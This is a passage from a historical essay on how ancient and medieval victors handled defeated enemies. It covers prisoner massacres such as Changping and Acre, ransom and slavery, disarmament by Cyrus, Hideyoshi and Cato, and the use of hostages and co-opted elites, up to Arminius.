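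The main account of the battle of Changping is by Sima Qian, a court historian who wrote about a century and a half later. Wu's *A Study on the Battle of Changping* uses it to reconstruct the campaign. The Qin and Zhao armies faced each other across a river, behind ramparts more than twenty kilometres long. After about three months of defeats, the king of Zhao replaced his general with Zhao Kuo, who went on the attack. The Qin commander, Bai Qi, staged a retreat to draw him forward and sent 25,000 soldiers and 5,000 cavalry to cut him off. After 46 days the trapped men had run out of food and tried to break out. Qin troops shot Zhao Kuo dead, and the whole army surrendered, including the men still behind the Zhao lines. Sima Qian puts the number of prisoners at about 400,000, which historians dispute.

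Bai Qi killed all the surrendered Zhao soldiers except the 240 youngest, whom he sent home. He explained that the soldiers were "capricious" and that he feared a revolt if he did not kill them all. Wu thinks he was referring to people from Shangdang, many of whom had fled to the Zhao army. Their king had ordered them to join Qin, but they went over to Zhao instead and then surrendered to Qin when Zhao lost. In Sima Qian's text, Bai Qi begins his explanation by recalling that the people of Shangdang had not wanted to belong to Qin, which supports Wu's reading.

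Bai Qi had practical worries too. Wu estimates the Qin army at about 300,000, including porters and other support staff. If Sima Qian's total is anywhere near right, the prisoners outnumbered their captors. They were also starving, and Bai Qi could feed them only from supplies his own side had hauled through the mountains.

Sima Qian does not explain why Bai Qi released the youngest prisoners, but they were too few to matter as soldiers and could tell people at home what had happened. Sima Qian writes that Zhao was terrified. He also reports that when the king of Qin ordered Bai Qi to kill himself three years later, the general said he deserved to die for tricking and killing the men who surrendered at Changping. This confession may have been added to give the story a moral, but it shows that Chinese writers saw the killing as a crime even though they understood the reason for it.

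Qin took more of Zhao's territory within months and besieged its capital, Handan, in 259, but the city held out for two years until armies from Chu and Wei relieved it. Wu finds that Qin then lost almost everything it had gained in the previous eight years.

Yan, another neighbour, misjudged Zhao's strength in 251 BC. According to the Chinese Text Project's *zhao shi jia*, a translation of Sima Qian's chapter on Zhao, Yan's chief minister told his king that Zhao's strong men had all died at Changping and that their orphans had not yet grown up. An adviser warned that the people of Zhao were used to war and that attacking them would be unwise even with five men against one. The king sent two armies anyway, one of them led by the minister. Zhao defeated both, killed the minister, and besieged Yan's capital the next year. Zhao's general Li Mu was still driving back Qin attacks in the late 230s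 BC. Zhao's king surrendered to Qin in 228 BC, 32 years after Changping and soon after he had put Li Mu to death.

The historian Mark Edward Lewis, whom Wu quotes, argues that no single state could match Qin after Changping. Wu replies that this had been true since 284 BC, when an alliance crushed the state of Qi, and that several states together could still beat Qin after Changping. Wu's argument about the balance of power is stronger, but Zhao might well have fallen in 259 BC if it had stood alone.

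### Xiang Yu's captives at Xin'an

Qin united China in 221 BC, but by 207 rebels were breaking up its empire. That year the Qin general Zhang Han was losing to Xiang Yu, the most powerful rebel commander, and feared that the emperor's chief minister would have him executed for it. Another rebel wrote to remind him that Bai Qi had won great victories for Qin and had still died on his ruler's orders. Zhang Han decided to surrender with his army.

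Sima Qian writes in his chapter on Xiang Yu (*xiang yu ben ji*, Chinese Text Project) that Xiang Yu accepted the surrender because his own food was running low. He first tried to use the captured army. He made Zhang Han a king, put another Qin officer in charge of the troops and sent them ahead as his vanguard on the march towards the Qin heartland.

The plan broke down at Xin'an. Qin troops had mistreated many of Xiang Yu's soldiers when they did forced labour or garrison duty in the Qin heartland, and those soldiers now treated the surrendered Qin men as slaves. The Qin men complained to each other that their generals had tricked them into surrendering. They said that if the invasion failed, the rebels would drag them off to the east and the Qin government would kill their parents, wives and children.

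Officers overheard this and told Xiang Yu. He concluded that the Qin soldiers were numerous and still disloyal, and that he would be in serious danger if they disobeyed him in the heartland. His men attacked them at night and, by Sima Qian's count, killed more than 200,000. Xiang Yu spared only Zhang Han and two other commanders.

Sima Qian reports that the soldiers complained, but not that they planned a mutiny. Xiang Yu's own men had caused much of the resentment, and he apparently did nothing to stop them. Still, he was about to lead these troops into the country where their families lived and where they could most easily desert or change sides.

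Xiang Yu then gave the three spared commanders kingdoms in the Qin heartland. In Sima Qian's history, the general Han Xin tells Xiang Yu's rival Liu Bang that the families of the dead hated all three, and that the region would be easy to take. Liu Bang conquered most of it in 206 BC and drew men and grain from it until he defeated Xiang Yu four years later. The killings had left the new kings with few willing defenders, and Liu Bang had also made himself popular there earlier by relaxing Qin's harsh laws.

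### The Athenian prisoners of 405 BC

The Spartans and their allies justified killing the Athenians captured at Aegospotami by what Athens had already done, whereas Bai Qi and Xiang Yu said they feared what their prisoners might do. Xenophon reports in *Xenophon in Seven Volumes Vol 1 and Vol 2* that Lysander asked the allies to decide the prisoners' fate. The allies complained that the Athenians had voted to cut off the right hand of every man they took alive if they won the battle, and that the Athenian general Philocles had thrown overboard the crews of two captured ships, one from Corinth and one from Andros.

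Sparta's allies resolved to kill every Athenian prisoner except Adeimantus, a general who had opposed the Athenian decree to mutilate prisoners when it came before the assembly. Some people accused him of betraying the fleet. Lysander asked Philocles what he deserved for starting such practices against Greeks, then had Philocles' throat cut. Plutarch says 3,000 Athenians were condemned. In his version of the decree, the Athenians meant to cut off only the right thumb, so that prisoners could not hold a spear but could still row.

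Giovannini (2001), in *La morale de la guerre en Grèce antique*, thinks the decree was probably a slander spread by Athens's enemies. There is no evidence that Athens ever carried it out. He finds that Greeks seldom killed soldiers taken in battle, and accepted such killing only as punishment for an offence such as sacrilege or an attack in peacetime. The allies therefore had a motive to invent or exaggerate an Athenian crime.

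The execution is not quite certain, because Diodorus says that Lysander killed only Philocles. Livius' *Aigospotamoi (11)* points out that Diodorus also says most of the Athenian force escaped to the nearby town of Sestos, whereas Xenophon says the Spartans captured nearly all of it. Xenophon is more likely to be right, as he was an Athenian in his twenties at the time and Diodorus wrote more than three centuries later.

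Revenge and the wishes of his allies explain Lysander's execution of the prisoners better than fear that they would fight again. That fear cannot have been his main reason, since he was sending Athenian garrisons home from other cities in the same weeks.

### Richard I and the garrison of Acre

In 1187 Saladin, the sultan of Egypt and Syria, destroyed the crusader army of Jerusalem at Hattin and captured its king, Guy of Lusignan. Saladin freed Guy the next year after Guy swore not to fight him again. Churchmen told Guy that the oath did not bind him, and in August 1189 he laid siege to the port of Acre, which Saladin had taken after Hattin. Richard I of England and Philip II of France later joined the siege, and the garrison surrendered on 12 July 1191.

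The garrison's commanders agreed the terms without Saladin's consent. The terms required him to pay 200,000 dinars for the garrison's lives, free more than a thousand Christian prisoners and return a relic of the True Cross that he had captured at Hattin. He accepted them but disputed how to carry them out. According to his biographer Baha al-Din, who was with him, Saladin offered the first instalment if Richard either released the garrison and took hostages in return or gave hostages of his own. Richard's envoys refused both and told Saladin to trust their word.

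On 20 August Richard had the prisoners led onto the plain outside Acre and killed in sight of Saladin's army. In a letter to the abbot of Clairvaux he put their number at about 2,600 and said that the deadline had passed and the agreement was void. He kept some of the leading men to exchange. Baha al-Din, who puts the number at 3,000, had heard two explanations. One was that the crusaders were avenging their own dead, and the other was that Richard was about to march south and did not want to leave so many enemies behind him.

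The second explanation fits the timing, because Richard left for Jaffa within days. His army needed its men and food for the march, and Saladin could gain by keeping him waiting. Saladin also had reason to be cautious, because he had already released one king on oath and was now at war with him again. After killing the garrison, Richard no longer had to guard it, but he gave up the money, the captives and the relic. Saladin's men then killed many of the crusaders they caught on the march.

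### Ransom, slavery, enlistment and blinding

Most victors chose something more profitable than a massacre. Giovannini finds that Greeks normally ransomed captured citizen soldiers, exchanged them or held them until a peace. The ransom for a man was 200 drachmas in the late sixth century BC. During a siege of Rhodes at the end of the fourth century, both sides agreed on ransoms of 1,000 drachmas for a free man and 500 for a slave. Ransom earned the victor money, but it also returned soldiers to the enemy.

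A captor could also make prisoners work. After a victory over Carthage in 480 BC, two Greek cities in Sicily made theirs build public buildings. But many of the Athenians whom Syracuse captured in 413 died of hunger, thirst or disease in the city's quarries. Syracuse sold most of the Athenians' allies. Selling prisoners saved the cost of guarding them, as long as there were buyers. Saladin sold so many captives after Hattin that the price in Damascus reportedly fell to three dinars. But he had about 200 Templars and Hospitallers, members of the crusaders' military orders, executed because they were committed to fighting him for life and he thought them too dangerous to ransom.

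A few valuable prisoners could be worth more than a large ransom. In 425 BC Athens captured 292 men on the island of Sphacteria, about 120 of them full Spartan citizens. It threatened to kill them if Sparta invaded Athenian territory again, a threat it could use only while they were alive. Sparta stopped its invasions, and its wish to recover the men helped bring about the peace of 421.

Releasing prisoners on parole, a promise not to fight, saved the captor food and guards but depended on the prisoners' honour, as Guy had shown. Enlisting them offered the greatest potential gain because it moved soldiers from the enemy's army to the captor's. Rome enlisted whole peoples, and Caesar enlisted the troops he captured at Corfinium. But Caesar's captives joined fellow Romans, whereas Xiang Yu put his among men who hated them.

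The Qin state that killed the prisoners at Changping also kept many defeated people alive. In *The Fate of the Defeated*, Yates (2022) concludes from official documents of the period that Qin sorted defeated enemies and people who resisted its rule into three categories. A state with enough clerks could handle the defeated case by case, which was hardly possible for a general who had to deal with a starving army.

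Mutilation disabled a soldier without killing him. In 1014 the Byzantine emperor Basil II trapped a Bulgarian army at the pass of Kleidion, in what is now south-western Bulgaria. John Skylitzes, a Byzantine historian of the later eleventh century, writes that Basil reportedly took 15,000 prisoners. He says that Basil blinded them, leaving one man in every hundred with one eye to lead the others home, and that the Bulgarian ruler Samuel collapsed at the sight and died two days later. The blinded men could not fight, and the Bulgarians had to feed them. Bulgaria still fought on until 1018, when a later ruler died in battle and Basil offered the nobles generous terms.

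### Whether it weakened the enemy

The clearest case of a massacre doing lasting damage is Argos, in southern Greece. In about 494 BC King Cleomenes of Sparta defeated its army and trapped the survivors in a sacred grove. Herodotus says Cleomenes called men out by name, claiming to have received their ransom, and killed about fifty before the others realised what was happening. He then burned the grove. The Argives put their losses at 6,000, and Herodotus reports that the city's slaves ran it until the sons of the dead grew up. When other Greeks asked for help against Persia in 481, the Argives wanted a thirty-year truce with Sparta first, so that their children could reach manhood.

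The minister from Yan expected the same effect at Zhao, but Zhao was a large state that could raise new armies and had been able to call on Chu and Wei when Qin attacked, whereas Argos was a single city. Massacring prisoners did the most harm to a community that had put nearly all its fighting men into one army and had nobody to protect it while the next generation grew up.

There is also evidence that killing prisoners made other people fight harder. The starving Athenians' long refusal to accept Sparta's terms may be one example, though they were thinking of what they had done to Melos as well as of their dead sailors. In the *Zhanguo ce*, a collection of speeches and stories about the period, Bai Qi warns the king of Qin against attacking Zhao again because its people had mourned together after Changping and were working hard to recover. Many speeches in the collection are invented, but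 Qin did attack again, and its siege of Handan, the Zhao capital, failed.

Soldiers could also learn not to trust an offer of quarter. Livy writes that the Samnites, while fighting their way into the town of Fregellae, announced that anyone who laid down his arms could leave unharmed. Many defenders did, and the Samnites surrounded them with fire and burned them to death. Those who kept their weapons forced their way out through the opposite gate.

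Killing prisoners could make other soldiers less willing to defend a town. After Richard had the prisoners at Acre killed, Saladin wanted to hold Ascalon, a port on the road to Egypt. The historian Ibn al-Athir reports that Saladin's commanders refused to garrison it unless he or one of his older sons joined them, because they feared the fate of the men at Acre. Saladin demolished the town instead. Richard faced no garrison when he arrived, but he spent months rebuilding the walls.

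Some governments wanted their soldiers to think surrender was hopeless. After Cannae, Hannibal offered to ransom about 8,000 Roman prisoners, but the Senate refused, although it was desperately short of men. According to Polybius, Hannibal hoped to raise money and make Roman troops less determined in battle, while the senators wanted their soldiers to know that they must win or die. Hannibal sold the prisoners, and more than twenty years later, in 194 BC, Greek cities bought the freedom of 1,200 of them and sent them home to Rome.

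## Disarmament, hostages and co-opted elites

In about 546 BC, King Cyrus of Persia conquered Lydia, a rich kingdom in what is now western Turkey, and captured its king, Croesus. He left a Persian in command of Sardis, the capital, and put a Lydian named Pactyes in charge of the treasure. After Cyrus left, Pactyes used the gold to hire soldiers and besieged the Persian commander in the citadel.

In Herodotus's *Histories*, Cyrus tells Croesus that he is inclined to sell all the Lydians as slaves. He compares himself to a man who has killed a father and spared the sons, because he took Croesus prisoner but gave the Lydians back their city. Croesus proposes that Cyrus pardon the Lydians but forbid them to own weapons, and have them wear soft boots and tunics under their cloaks and teach their sons to play the lyre, sing, dance and keep shops. He promises that they will soon "become women instead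 of men" and that Cyrus will not need to fear another revolt.

Herodotus adds that Croesus wanted to save the Lydians from slavery and knew he needed a plausible argument. He also feared that if they escaped this time, they might rebel later and the Persians would destroy them. Cyrus agreed, and sent a Mede named Mazares to give the Lydians their new orders and to enslave everyone else who had joined the attack on Sardis.

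Croesus's plan was to take the Lydians' weapons, which would immediately leave them unable to fight, and to school their sons so that the next generation would not want to. The schooling part of the story may be a Greek invention. Many Greeks of Herodotus's time thought of the Lydians as soft-living traders, and the story explains how a people he calls the bravest in Asia came to live that way. The disarmament did not last. Herodotus later writes that Lydians marched in King Xerxes's army when it invaded Greece in 480 BC, carrying weapons much like the Greeks' own. By then Persia wanted the Lydians as soldiers, so it could not keep them disarmed.

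### Banning smiths

In the eleventh century BC the Philistines, who lived on the coast of what is now Israel and Gaza, dominated the Israelites in the hills. Chapter 13 of 1 Samuel says that the Philistines allowed no smiths in Israel, so that the Israelites could not make swords or spears. Israelite farmers had to go to the Philistines to have their ploughshares, axes and sickles sharpened, and paid two-thirds of a shekel to sharpen a ploughshare. When the armies met, King Saul and his son Jonathan were the only Israelites with a sword or spear.

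A ban on smiths takes effect slowly, as old weapons break or rust and people cannot replace them. It is easier to enforce than a ban on weapons, because a forge makes smoke and noise while a spear can be hidden in any house. The Philistines also left farmers a legal way to keep their tools sharp, which reduced the need for secret forges and earned the Philistines some money.

The Israelites could still fight with slings, clubs and farm axes. In the next chapter, Jonathan and his armour-bearer kill about twenty men at a Philistine outpost, the Philistines panic, and trained Hebrews serving in the Philistine camp join the Israelites, presumably bringing their weapons. The writers had a religious reason to exaggerate how poorly armed Israel was, since it made the victory look more miraculous. Two chapters before the account of the weapons shortage, Saul's army destroys the Ammonites with no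 mention of any shortage.

Pliny the Elder, a Roman encyclopaedist of the first century AD, reports a similar rule imposed on Rome itself. He says the Etruscan king Porsenna granted the Romans a treaty in about 508 BC that let them use iron only for farming. Livy leaves this out and says Porsenna made peace partly because he admired Roman courage. Roman writers had little reason to invent such a humiliating clause, so it may well be genuine. But it would have been hard to enforce, because a smith who could make a ploughshare could also make a spearhead, and in Livy's account Porsenna withdrew his garrison from the hill overlooking Rome in exchange for hostages.

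### Collecting weapons

After Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC, the First Emperor had the weapons of the whole empire brought to his capital, Xianyang. Sima Qian writes that the emperor's workers melted them down into bells and twelve bronze statues of about thirty tonnes each. The emperor also moved 120,000 rich and powerful families to Xianyang, where he could watch the people most able to lead a revolt.

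The First Emperor of Qin could not confiscate the weapons of his own soldiers and arsenals, since he needed them to keep order. In 209 BC two conscripts, Chen Sheng and Wu Guang, killed the officers escorting them and raised a revolt with 900 men. The Han scholar Jia Yi wrote that they cut down trees to make weapons and used poles for banners. The confiscation left the rebels poorly armed for only a few weeks. They captured one county town after another, and Sima Qian says that they had 600 or 700 chariots and more than 1,000 horsemen by the time they reached the city of Chen.

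In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who had almost finished unifying Japan, issued an edict known as the sword hunt, which forbade farmers to own swords, bows, spears or guns. His stated reason was that armed farmers withheld their taxes and plotted uprisings. He promised to use the metal for nails and clamps in a hall for a great statue of the Buddha in Kyoto, which he said would benefit the farmers in this life and the next.

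Local lords collected the weapons, and Hideyoshi did not have to supervise them closely because they wanted obedient taxpayers as much as he did. Officials in one district of Kaga province listed more than 1,000 long swords and about 1,500 short ones. But the lords relied on village headmen to gather the weapons, and a village could hand over its worst swords and keep the rest. The historian Fujiki Hisashi argued that villages kept many weapons and that the sword hunt mainly took away farmers' right to wear a sword in public, which now marked out the warrior class. Villagers still used guns against wild boar and deer.

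In 1637 farmers and masterless samurai in Shimabara, in western Japan, rebelled and held a disused castle for months against an army of more than 100,000. Over the next two centuries Japanese farmers often protested but seldom used the guns they still had. If Fujiki is right, this peace depended less on how many swords Hideyoshi and his successors collected than on a social order in which both lords and village leaders stood to lose from war.

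### Demolishing walls

Rome had tried disarmament in Spain before Cato the Elder arrived as consul in 195 BC. Appian's *Wars in Spain* records that in 205 the Romans fined the tribes that had joined a revolt, took their weapons, demanded hostages and strengthened the garrisons. By 197 the Spaniards were in revolt again, thinking Rome too busy with its wars in Italy and Macedonia to respond. When Cato landed at Emporiae, in the north-east, 40,000 men gathered against him, according to Appian.

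After defeating rebels in Spain, Cato confiscated their weapons. Livy says that some Spaniards killed themselves because they thought life without arms was not worth living. Cato then asked the town leaders how to prevent further revolts. When they said nothing, he ordered the towns to pull down their walls. Plutarch's *Marcus Cato* (1914 translation) cites Polybius for the claim that all the cities in the region did so on a single day.

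According to Appian, Cato got the towns to demolish their walls by sending each a sealed letter ordering it to do so at once or face enslavement. He timed the letters to arrive on the same day. No town knew whether its neighbours had received the same order, and none had time to ask, so each feared being the only one to refuse. A joint refusal might have succeeded, but the towns had almost no chance to arrange one.

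Demolishing walls also suited a conqueror because a town could not hide its wall as it could its weapons, and a passing official could see whether it was still standing. Without a wall, the townspeople could not hold out long enough to make a revolt hard to suppress. They could still fight in the open or retreat to the hills, and many did. Livy reports a large number of revolts after Cato went home in 194. Cato boasted that he had taken more cities than he spent days in Spain, and Plutarch gives the total as 400, but most of these were probably small hill villages.

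Towns could also rebuild. In 154 BC the people of Segeda, in north-eastern Spain, began a new wall about seven kilometres long. The Senate objected that a treaty made some 25 years earlier forbade it. The Segedans answered that the treaty banned founding new cities but not fortifying existing ones. Rome sent an army of nearly 30,000 men before the wall was finished. The war that followed continued, with interruptions, until the Romans destroyed Numantia in 133.

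### The Iceni and the limits of disarmament

Disarmament could also provoke a war with people who had been at peace. In AD 47 the new Roman governor of Britain, Publius Ostorius Scapula, found hostile tribes raiding Rome's allies. The historian Tacitus, in a translation on Classical Wisdom, says Ostorius drove them back and then prepared to disarm everyone he suspected in the area already under Roman control. They included the Iceni of modern Norfolk, a strong people who had joined Rome voluntarily and never lost a battle to it.

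The Iceni were the first to resist disarmament. They and their neighbours chose a battlefield behind an earth bank with a narrow entrance that kept cavalry out. Ostorius attacked without his legions, made his horsemen fight on foot and trapped the defenders inside their own barrier. Tacitus thinks the victory steadied other tribes that had been wavering between war and peace. But the Iceni had been Roman allies, and they became enemies because Ostorius treated them as enemies. A loyal people that disarmed had to depend on Rome for protection from its neighbours.

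Rome let the Iceni keep a king, and they evidently did not stay disarmed. When the king died in about AD 60, Roman officials plundered his territory. Tacitus, quoted in World History Encyclopedia's *Tacitus on Boudicca's Revolt*, writes that the Romans flogged his widow Boudicca, raped her daughters, stripped the leading Iceni of their inherited positions and treated the king's relatives as slaves. The Iceni and the neighbouring Trinovantes then took up arms and burned three Roman towns, including London.

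The historian Ramsay MacMullen described a common pattern in which Rome conquered a people, quickly confiscated their hidden weapons and then taxed them until they rebelled. He relied on accounts of particular peoples losing their arms, and on a Roman law against public violence that he read as a general ban. Peter Brunt disagreed in a 1975 article, *Did Rome Disarm Her Subjects?* Brunt concludes, in passages reproduced in rogueclassicism's *On Rome Disarming Her Subjects*, that disarmament was "far from normal and, where attempted, without lasting effect".

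Brunt thought Rome kept the peace by winning over local magnates. Rome protected their position at home and later gave them a growing share in running the empire. The magnates were also best able to see that a revolt would probably fail, and ordinary people could hardly organise one without them. Rome armed many of its subjects to serve in its army. In Brunt's view, disarmament was a temporary measure, used when a people surrendered or where Rome expected trouble.

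The cases of failed disarmament support him. In 187 BC the Friniates, a Ligurian people in the Apennines, surrendered to a Roman consul but did not hand over their weapons in good faith, and they fled to a mountain when he rebuked them. He had to fight them again, and Livy says the Romans then searched for their arms "with greater care". The Aduatuci hid a third of their weapons from Caesar. A commander did not know how many weapons a people owned, so he could not tell when he had collected them all.

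Still, Brunt's argument applies best to settled provinces. At the moment of surrender, when a victor had few men and no reliable allies inside a town, even a few months without weapons could matter a great deal, as at Carthage in 149 BC.

### Who became a hostage

A conqueror could leave a people armed and still discourage revolt by holding its leaders' relatives. The Latin *obses* usually meant a person handed over by a community as a pledge that it would keep an agreement, not a kidnapping victim, as "hostage" now suggests. Walker (2005) collects the ancient evidence in *Hostages in Republican Rome*. Equals sometimes exchanged hostages, as Macedonia and Illyria did when they allied against Rome in 168 BC. Walker finds no historical case of Rome exchanging hostages as an equal, because it rarely accepted another state as one.

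Captors wanted people whom the other side would miss. In the 31 Roman cases where Walker could establish the hostages' sex, 28 involved only males. Greeks took women more often than Romans did. Augustus, the first Roman emperor, began demanding women from some northern peoples because he thought they did not care enough about losing men. Romans also preferred to take people's sons and daughters, though these could be adults. The treaty of 201 BC with Carthage required hostages aged 14 to 30, and the treaty of 188 BC with the Seleucid king Antiochus III required hostages aged 18 to 40.

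Hostages often lived comfortably. Rome sent many to towns in central Italy, and the state built a house in Rome for Antiochus, a son of the Seleucid king. After he became king, his envoy told the Senate that Rome had treated him as a king rather than a hostage. The treaty of 188 let the Seleucids replace most of the other hostages every three years, which eased the burden on each family.

Allen (2006), in *Hostages and Hostage-Taking in the Roman Empire*, shows that Romans saw hostages as more than security for a debt. He also discusses them as guests, trophies, adopted sons and students. Hostages mattered to generals as trophies, and Thijs (2016), in *Hostages of Rome*, notes that commanders displayed them in triumphal parades as proof that a war was over. In 197 BC the Senate refused a triumph to the consul Quintus Minucius, partly because he had no hostages to show for the surrenders he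 claimed.

It is difficult to measure how well hostages prevented revolts. Walker counts 218 occasions on which one side took hostages, and about 35 revolts that followed, or 16 per cent. In Caesar's campaigns in Gaul, where the record is fuller, the figure is about 27 per cent. These rates do not show how many communities would have rebelled without hostages. Some were too weak to try, and many had a garrison nearby. But victors probably took hostages mostly from people they distrusted, which makes the low rates more impressive.

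The behaviour of people planning a revolt is better evidence that holding hostages worked. In about 440 BC the Samians rescued their hostages from the island of Lemnos, where Athens was holding them, before openly breaking with Athens. In Spain several peoples stayed with Carthage until it lost control of their hostages. When the Roman general Scipio captured New Carthage in 209 BC, he found Spanish hostages there and returned them in exchange for alliances. Caesar lost control of his Gallic hostages in 52 BC, when the Aedui changed sides, seized those he had left in one of their towns, and used them to press other Gauls to join Vercingetorix. Hostages gave whoever held them power over their families, so a captor who could not guard them might lose that power to his enemy.

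### Tarentum, 212 BC

During Hannibal's war in Italy, Rome held hostages from Tarentum and Thurii, two Greek cities in the south. Livy says the Romans guarded them lightly because neither the hostages nor their cities had anything to gain by deceiving Rome. In 212 BC a Tarentine envoy named Phileas bribed two attendants and led the hostages out of Rome by night. The Romans caught them at Tarracina, about 100 kilometres away, brought them back, flogged them and threw them from the Tarpeian Rock, a cliff on the Capitoline Hill.

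The executions enraged the hostages' relatives and friends. About thirteen young Tarentine nobles plotted with Hannibal and let him into the city at night, leaving the Romans only the citadel. Thurii soon went over to him too. The Romans had killed the hostages for running away, before either city had rebelled, and so lost their hold over the families when they most needed it.

A hostage protects an agreement only while he is alive. If his captor kills him, his family no longer has to fear for him and has a new reason to fight, which is close to the problem Diodotus raised about Mytilene. If the captor never kills any hostages, families may stop believing the threat. The Romans could have taken an obvious middle course with the Tarentine hostages by locking them up more securely. Walker calls their executions legal but shortsighted.

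Captors seem to have understood this, because they seldom killed hostages after a revolt. Walker can establish what Rome or its generals did with the hostages in only a few cases. The 300 young Carthaginians whom Rome took in 149 BC spent the rest of their lives in honourable custody in Italy, even though Rome burned their city. When the Spanish allies of the Roman rebel general Sertorius began to desert him in the 70s BC, he killed some of their sons and sold others. His successor sent the remaining hostages home to calm their families. Under the emperors, Roman law prohibited killing hostages without the emperor's permission.

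Thijs infers that because hostages were rarely punished, they must have served other purposes, above all as a visible sign of good faith. This is partly right, but a threat can work without being carried out. Rome often responded to disloyalty by demanding more hostages, and it is unlikely to have done so if it thought hostages had no effect.

### The Achaeans and Demetrius

Rome could also weaken a state by detaining its politicians. The Achaean League had been Rome's ally in the war that ended the Macedonian monarchy in 168 BC, but a pro-Roman Achaean named Callicrates accused his opponents of having favoured Macedon. A Roman envoy demanded that the league condemn the guilty men before he named them. Xenon, a former general of the league, said he was innocent and would stand trial even in Rome. The envoy used this offer as grounds to send more than 1,000 Achaeans to Italy, where Rome never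 tried them and dispersed most of them among the towns of Etruria.

Polybius was one of them. Roos (2022), in *Polybius the Non-hostage*, points out that no surviving ancient author calls him a hostage. The detained Achaeans were not held to guarantee a treaty, so nothing the league did could entitle them to go home. The league sent embassies to ask for their release in 164, 159, 155 and 153 BC, but all failed. In 151 the Senate agreed to release the roughly 300 who were still alive, after Cato complained about spending a day discussing whether some old Greeks should be buried in Italy or Achaea.

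The detention left Callicrates and his friends in control of the league for sixteen years, but it also made them hated. Polybius writes that children in the street called them traitors. Within five years of the prisoners' return the league was at war with Rome, though its quarrel with Sparta was the immediate cause. Polybius had meanwhile become a close friend of Scipio Aemilianus, whose family arranged for Polybius to stay in Rome. Rome apparently had not planned to gain a helper this way, but after it destroyed Corinth, Polybius did valuable work helping to settle the affairs of the Greek cities under Roman supervision.

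Polybius also helped another detainee escape. Demetrius, a grandson of Antiochus III, had come to Rome as a boy to replace his uncle Antiochus as a hostage. The uncle then took the Seleucid throne, which Demetrius might have claimed. For the rest of Antiochus's reign, Rome's best means of pressure on him was the possibility of sending Demetrius home, so killing Demetrius would have helped the king by removing a rival.

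Antiochus died in 164, leaving a nine-year-old son. Demetrius, now in his early twenties, told the Senate it was unjust to hold him as security for his cousin, and asked to go home. The senators refused twice, because they thought a child on the throne would suit Rome better. In 162 Demetrius said he was going hunting, boarded a Carthaginian ship a friend had hired, and sailed for Syria. Soldiers there killed the boy king, and Demetrius took the throne.

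The Senate no longer had a hostage to threaten, but it could still encourage Demetrius's rivals. He had said he regarded the senators as his fathers and their sons as his brothers, and he tried to stay on good terms with Rome as king, but Rome never treated him as a friend. The Senate endorsed a rebel governor in Babylon, and later Alexander Balas, who claimed to be a son of Antiochus. Demetrius died in battle against Balas in 150.

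### Schooling, marriage, office and land

Co-optation, or winning over a people's leaders by giving them a stake in the conqueror's rule, avoided the weakness of relying on threats alone. Like a hostage's family, co-opted leaders had something to lose by disobeying, but they also benefited for as long as the conqueror stayed in power.

Co-opting elites often began with education, because captors already held their children. Before Sertorius turned on his Spanish pupils, he schooled them in Greek and Latin at Osca, dressed them like young Romans and promised them a share in government. Plutarch says that he was really holding them hostage, but that their fathers were delighted. Agricola, governor of Britain from AD 77 or 78, had the sons of British chiefs educated in the Roman manner. Tacitus, his son-in-law, wrote that the Britons called this civilisation, although it was part of their slavery.

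Historians disagree about whether Rome meant to turn hostages into friends. Walker considers it a secondary aim, citing Rome's preference for young hostages and its good treatment of hostages in general. Thijs thinks it was a welcome accident, since Rome did not usually choose the sons next in line to rule. Whether or not Rome intended it, a hostage's closeness to Rome could ruin him after he went home. Another Demetrius, a son of Philip V of Macedon, came home from Rome in 191 BC with powerful Roman friends. When the Senate openly favoured him, his brother Perseus accused him of treason and their father had him killed. Vonones, a Parthian prince who grew up in Rome, became king of Parthia in about AD 6, but his subjects found him too foreign and drove him out within a few years.

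Marriage tied families together more tightly. At Susa in 324 BC Alexander married a daughter of the last Persian king and gave Iranian noblewomen to about eighty of his officers. Many of these marriages probably ended soon after his death the next year, when the officers no longer needed to please him. Seleucus, one of the officers, stayed married to Apama, and their son inherited an empire that included much of Iran.

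Holding imperial office gave local nobles power that depended on the empire's survival. In AD 48 the emperor Claudius proposed admitting leading Gauls to the Roman Senate. Opponents complained that these men's ancestors had besieged Caesar at Alesia. In Tacitus's version of his reply, Claudius said that Sparta and Athens had failed, despite their military strength, because they treated the people they conquered as foreigners. The Senate admitted the Aedui first, less than a century after they had joined Vercingetorix's revolt against Rome.

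A grant of land could keep a family loyal for generations, but only while the ruler who gave it could protect it. Demaratus, an exiled Spartan king, joined Xerxes's invasion of Greece, and the Persians gave him several towns in what is now western Turkey. Xenophon reports that Demaratus's descendants still ruled there in 399 BC. That year they joined a Spartan army that had come to fight Persia.

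### Arminius

The Cherusci, a Germanic people between the Weser and the Elbe, came under Roman influence during Augustus's campaigns. Arminius, the son of one of their leading men, commanded troops in the Roman army and received Roman citizenship and equestrian rank, just below that of senator. By AD 9 he often dined with Quinctilius Varus, the governor of Germany. Varus trusted him so much that he ignored a warning from Segestes, another Cheruscan noble, that Arminius was planning a revolt. Segestes urged Varus to arrest all the Cheruscan leaders, including Segestes himself, arguing that the people would attempt nothing without them.

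That autumn Arminius told Varus about an uprising some distance away and persuaded him to march there through forest and marsh. Germanic warriors attacked the column over several days and destroyed three legions, perhaps 15,000 men or more. Varus killed himself. Archaeologists have found much of what is probably the battlefield at Kalkriese, in north-western Germany.

Arminius could plan the ambush because Rome had taught him how its army marched and fought, and because Varus believed him. Both advantages depended on his rank. The historian Dieter Timpe suggested in 1970 that the attack began as a mutiny by German troops in Roman service. If so, arming and promoting subjects was even more dangerous. Ancient writers put more of the blame on Varus. Cassius Dio says that he gave the Germans orders as if they were slaves and demanded money from them as subjects. Local leaders were losing their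 power to Roman courts and tax collectors, so Rome was taking away the position it had offered them.

Other members of the same family chose differently. Arminius's brother Flavus stayed in the Roman army and lost an eye fighting for it. Tacitus has the brothers argue across the river Weser in AD 16. Flavus lists his higher pay, his decorations and the mercy Rome shows to those who submit, while Arminius mocks the poor rewards of his brother's slavery. Segestes had already gone over to the Romans, bringing his pregnant daughter Thusnelda, Arminius's wife. She gave birth to their son in captivity, and Arminius never recovered either of them. Tacitus says their capture enraged Arminius rather than restraining him.

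Rome soon stopped trying to hold the land beyond the Rhine, and relatives killed Arminius a few years later because they thought he wanted to be king. By AD 47 the Cherusci had lost so many nobles in civil wars that they asked Rome for a ruler. The emperor sent them Flavus's son Italicus, who had grown up in Rome. They welcomed him at first, then split over whether he was a Roman agent. He won a battle against his opponents, but the Cherusci later drove him out. He returned with the help of a neighbouring people, the Langobardi.

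## The Mongol demand for submission

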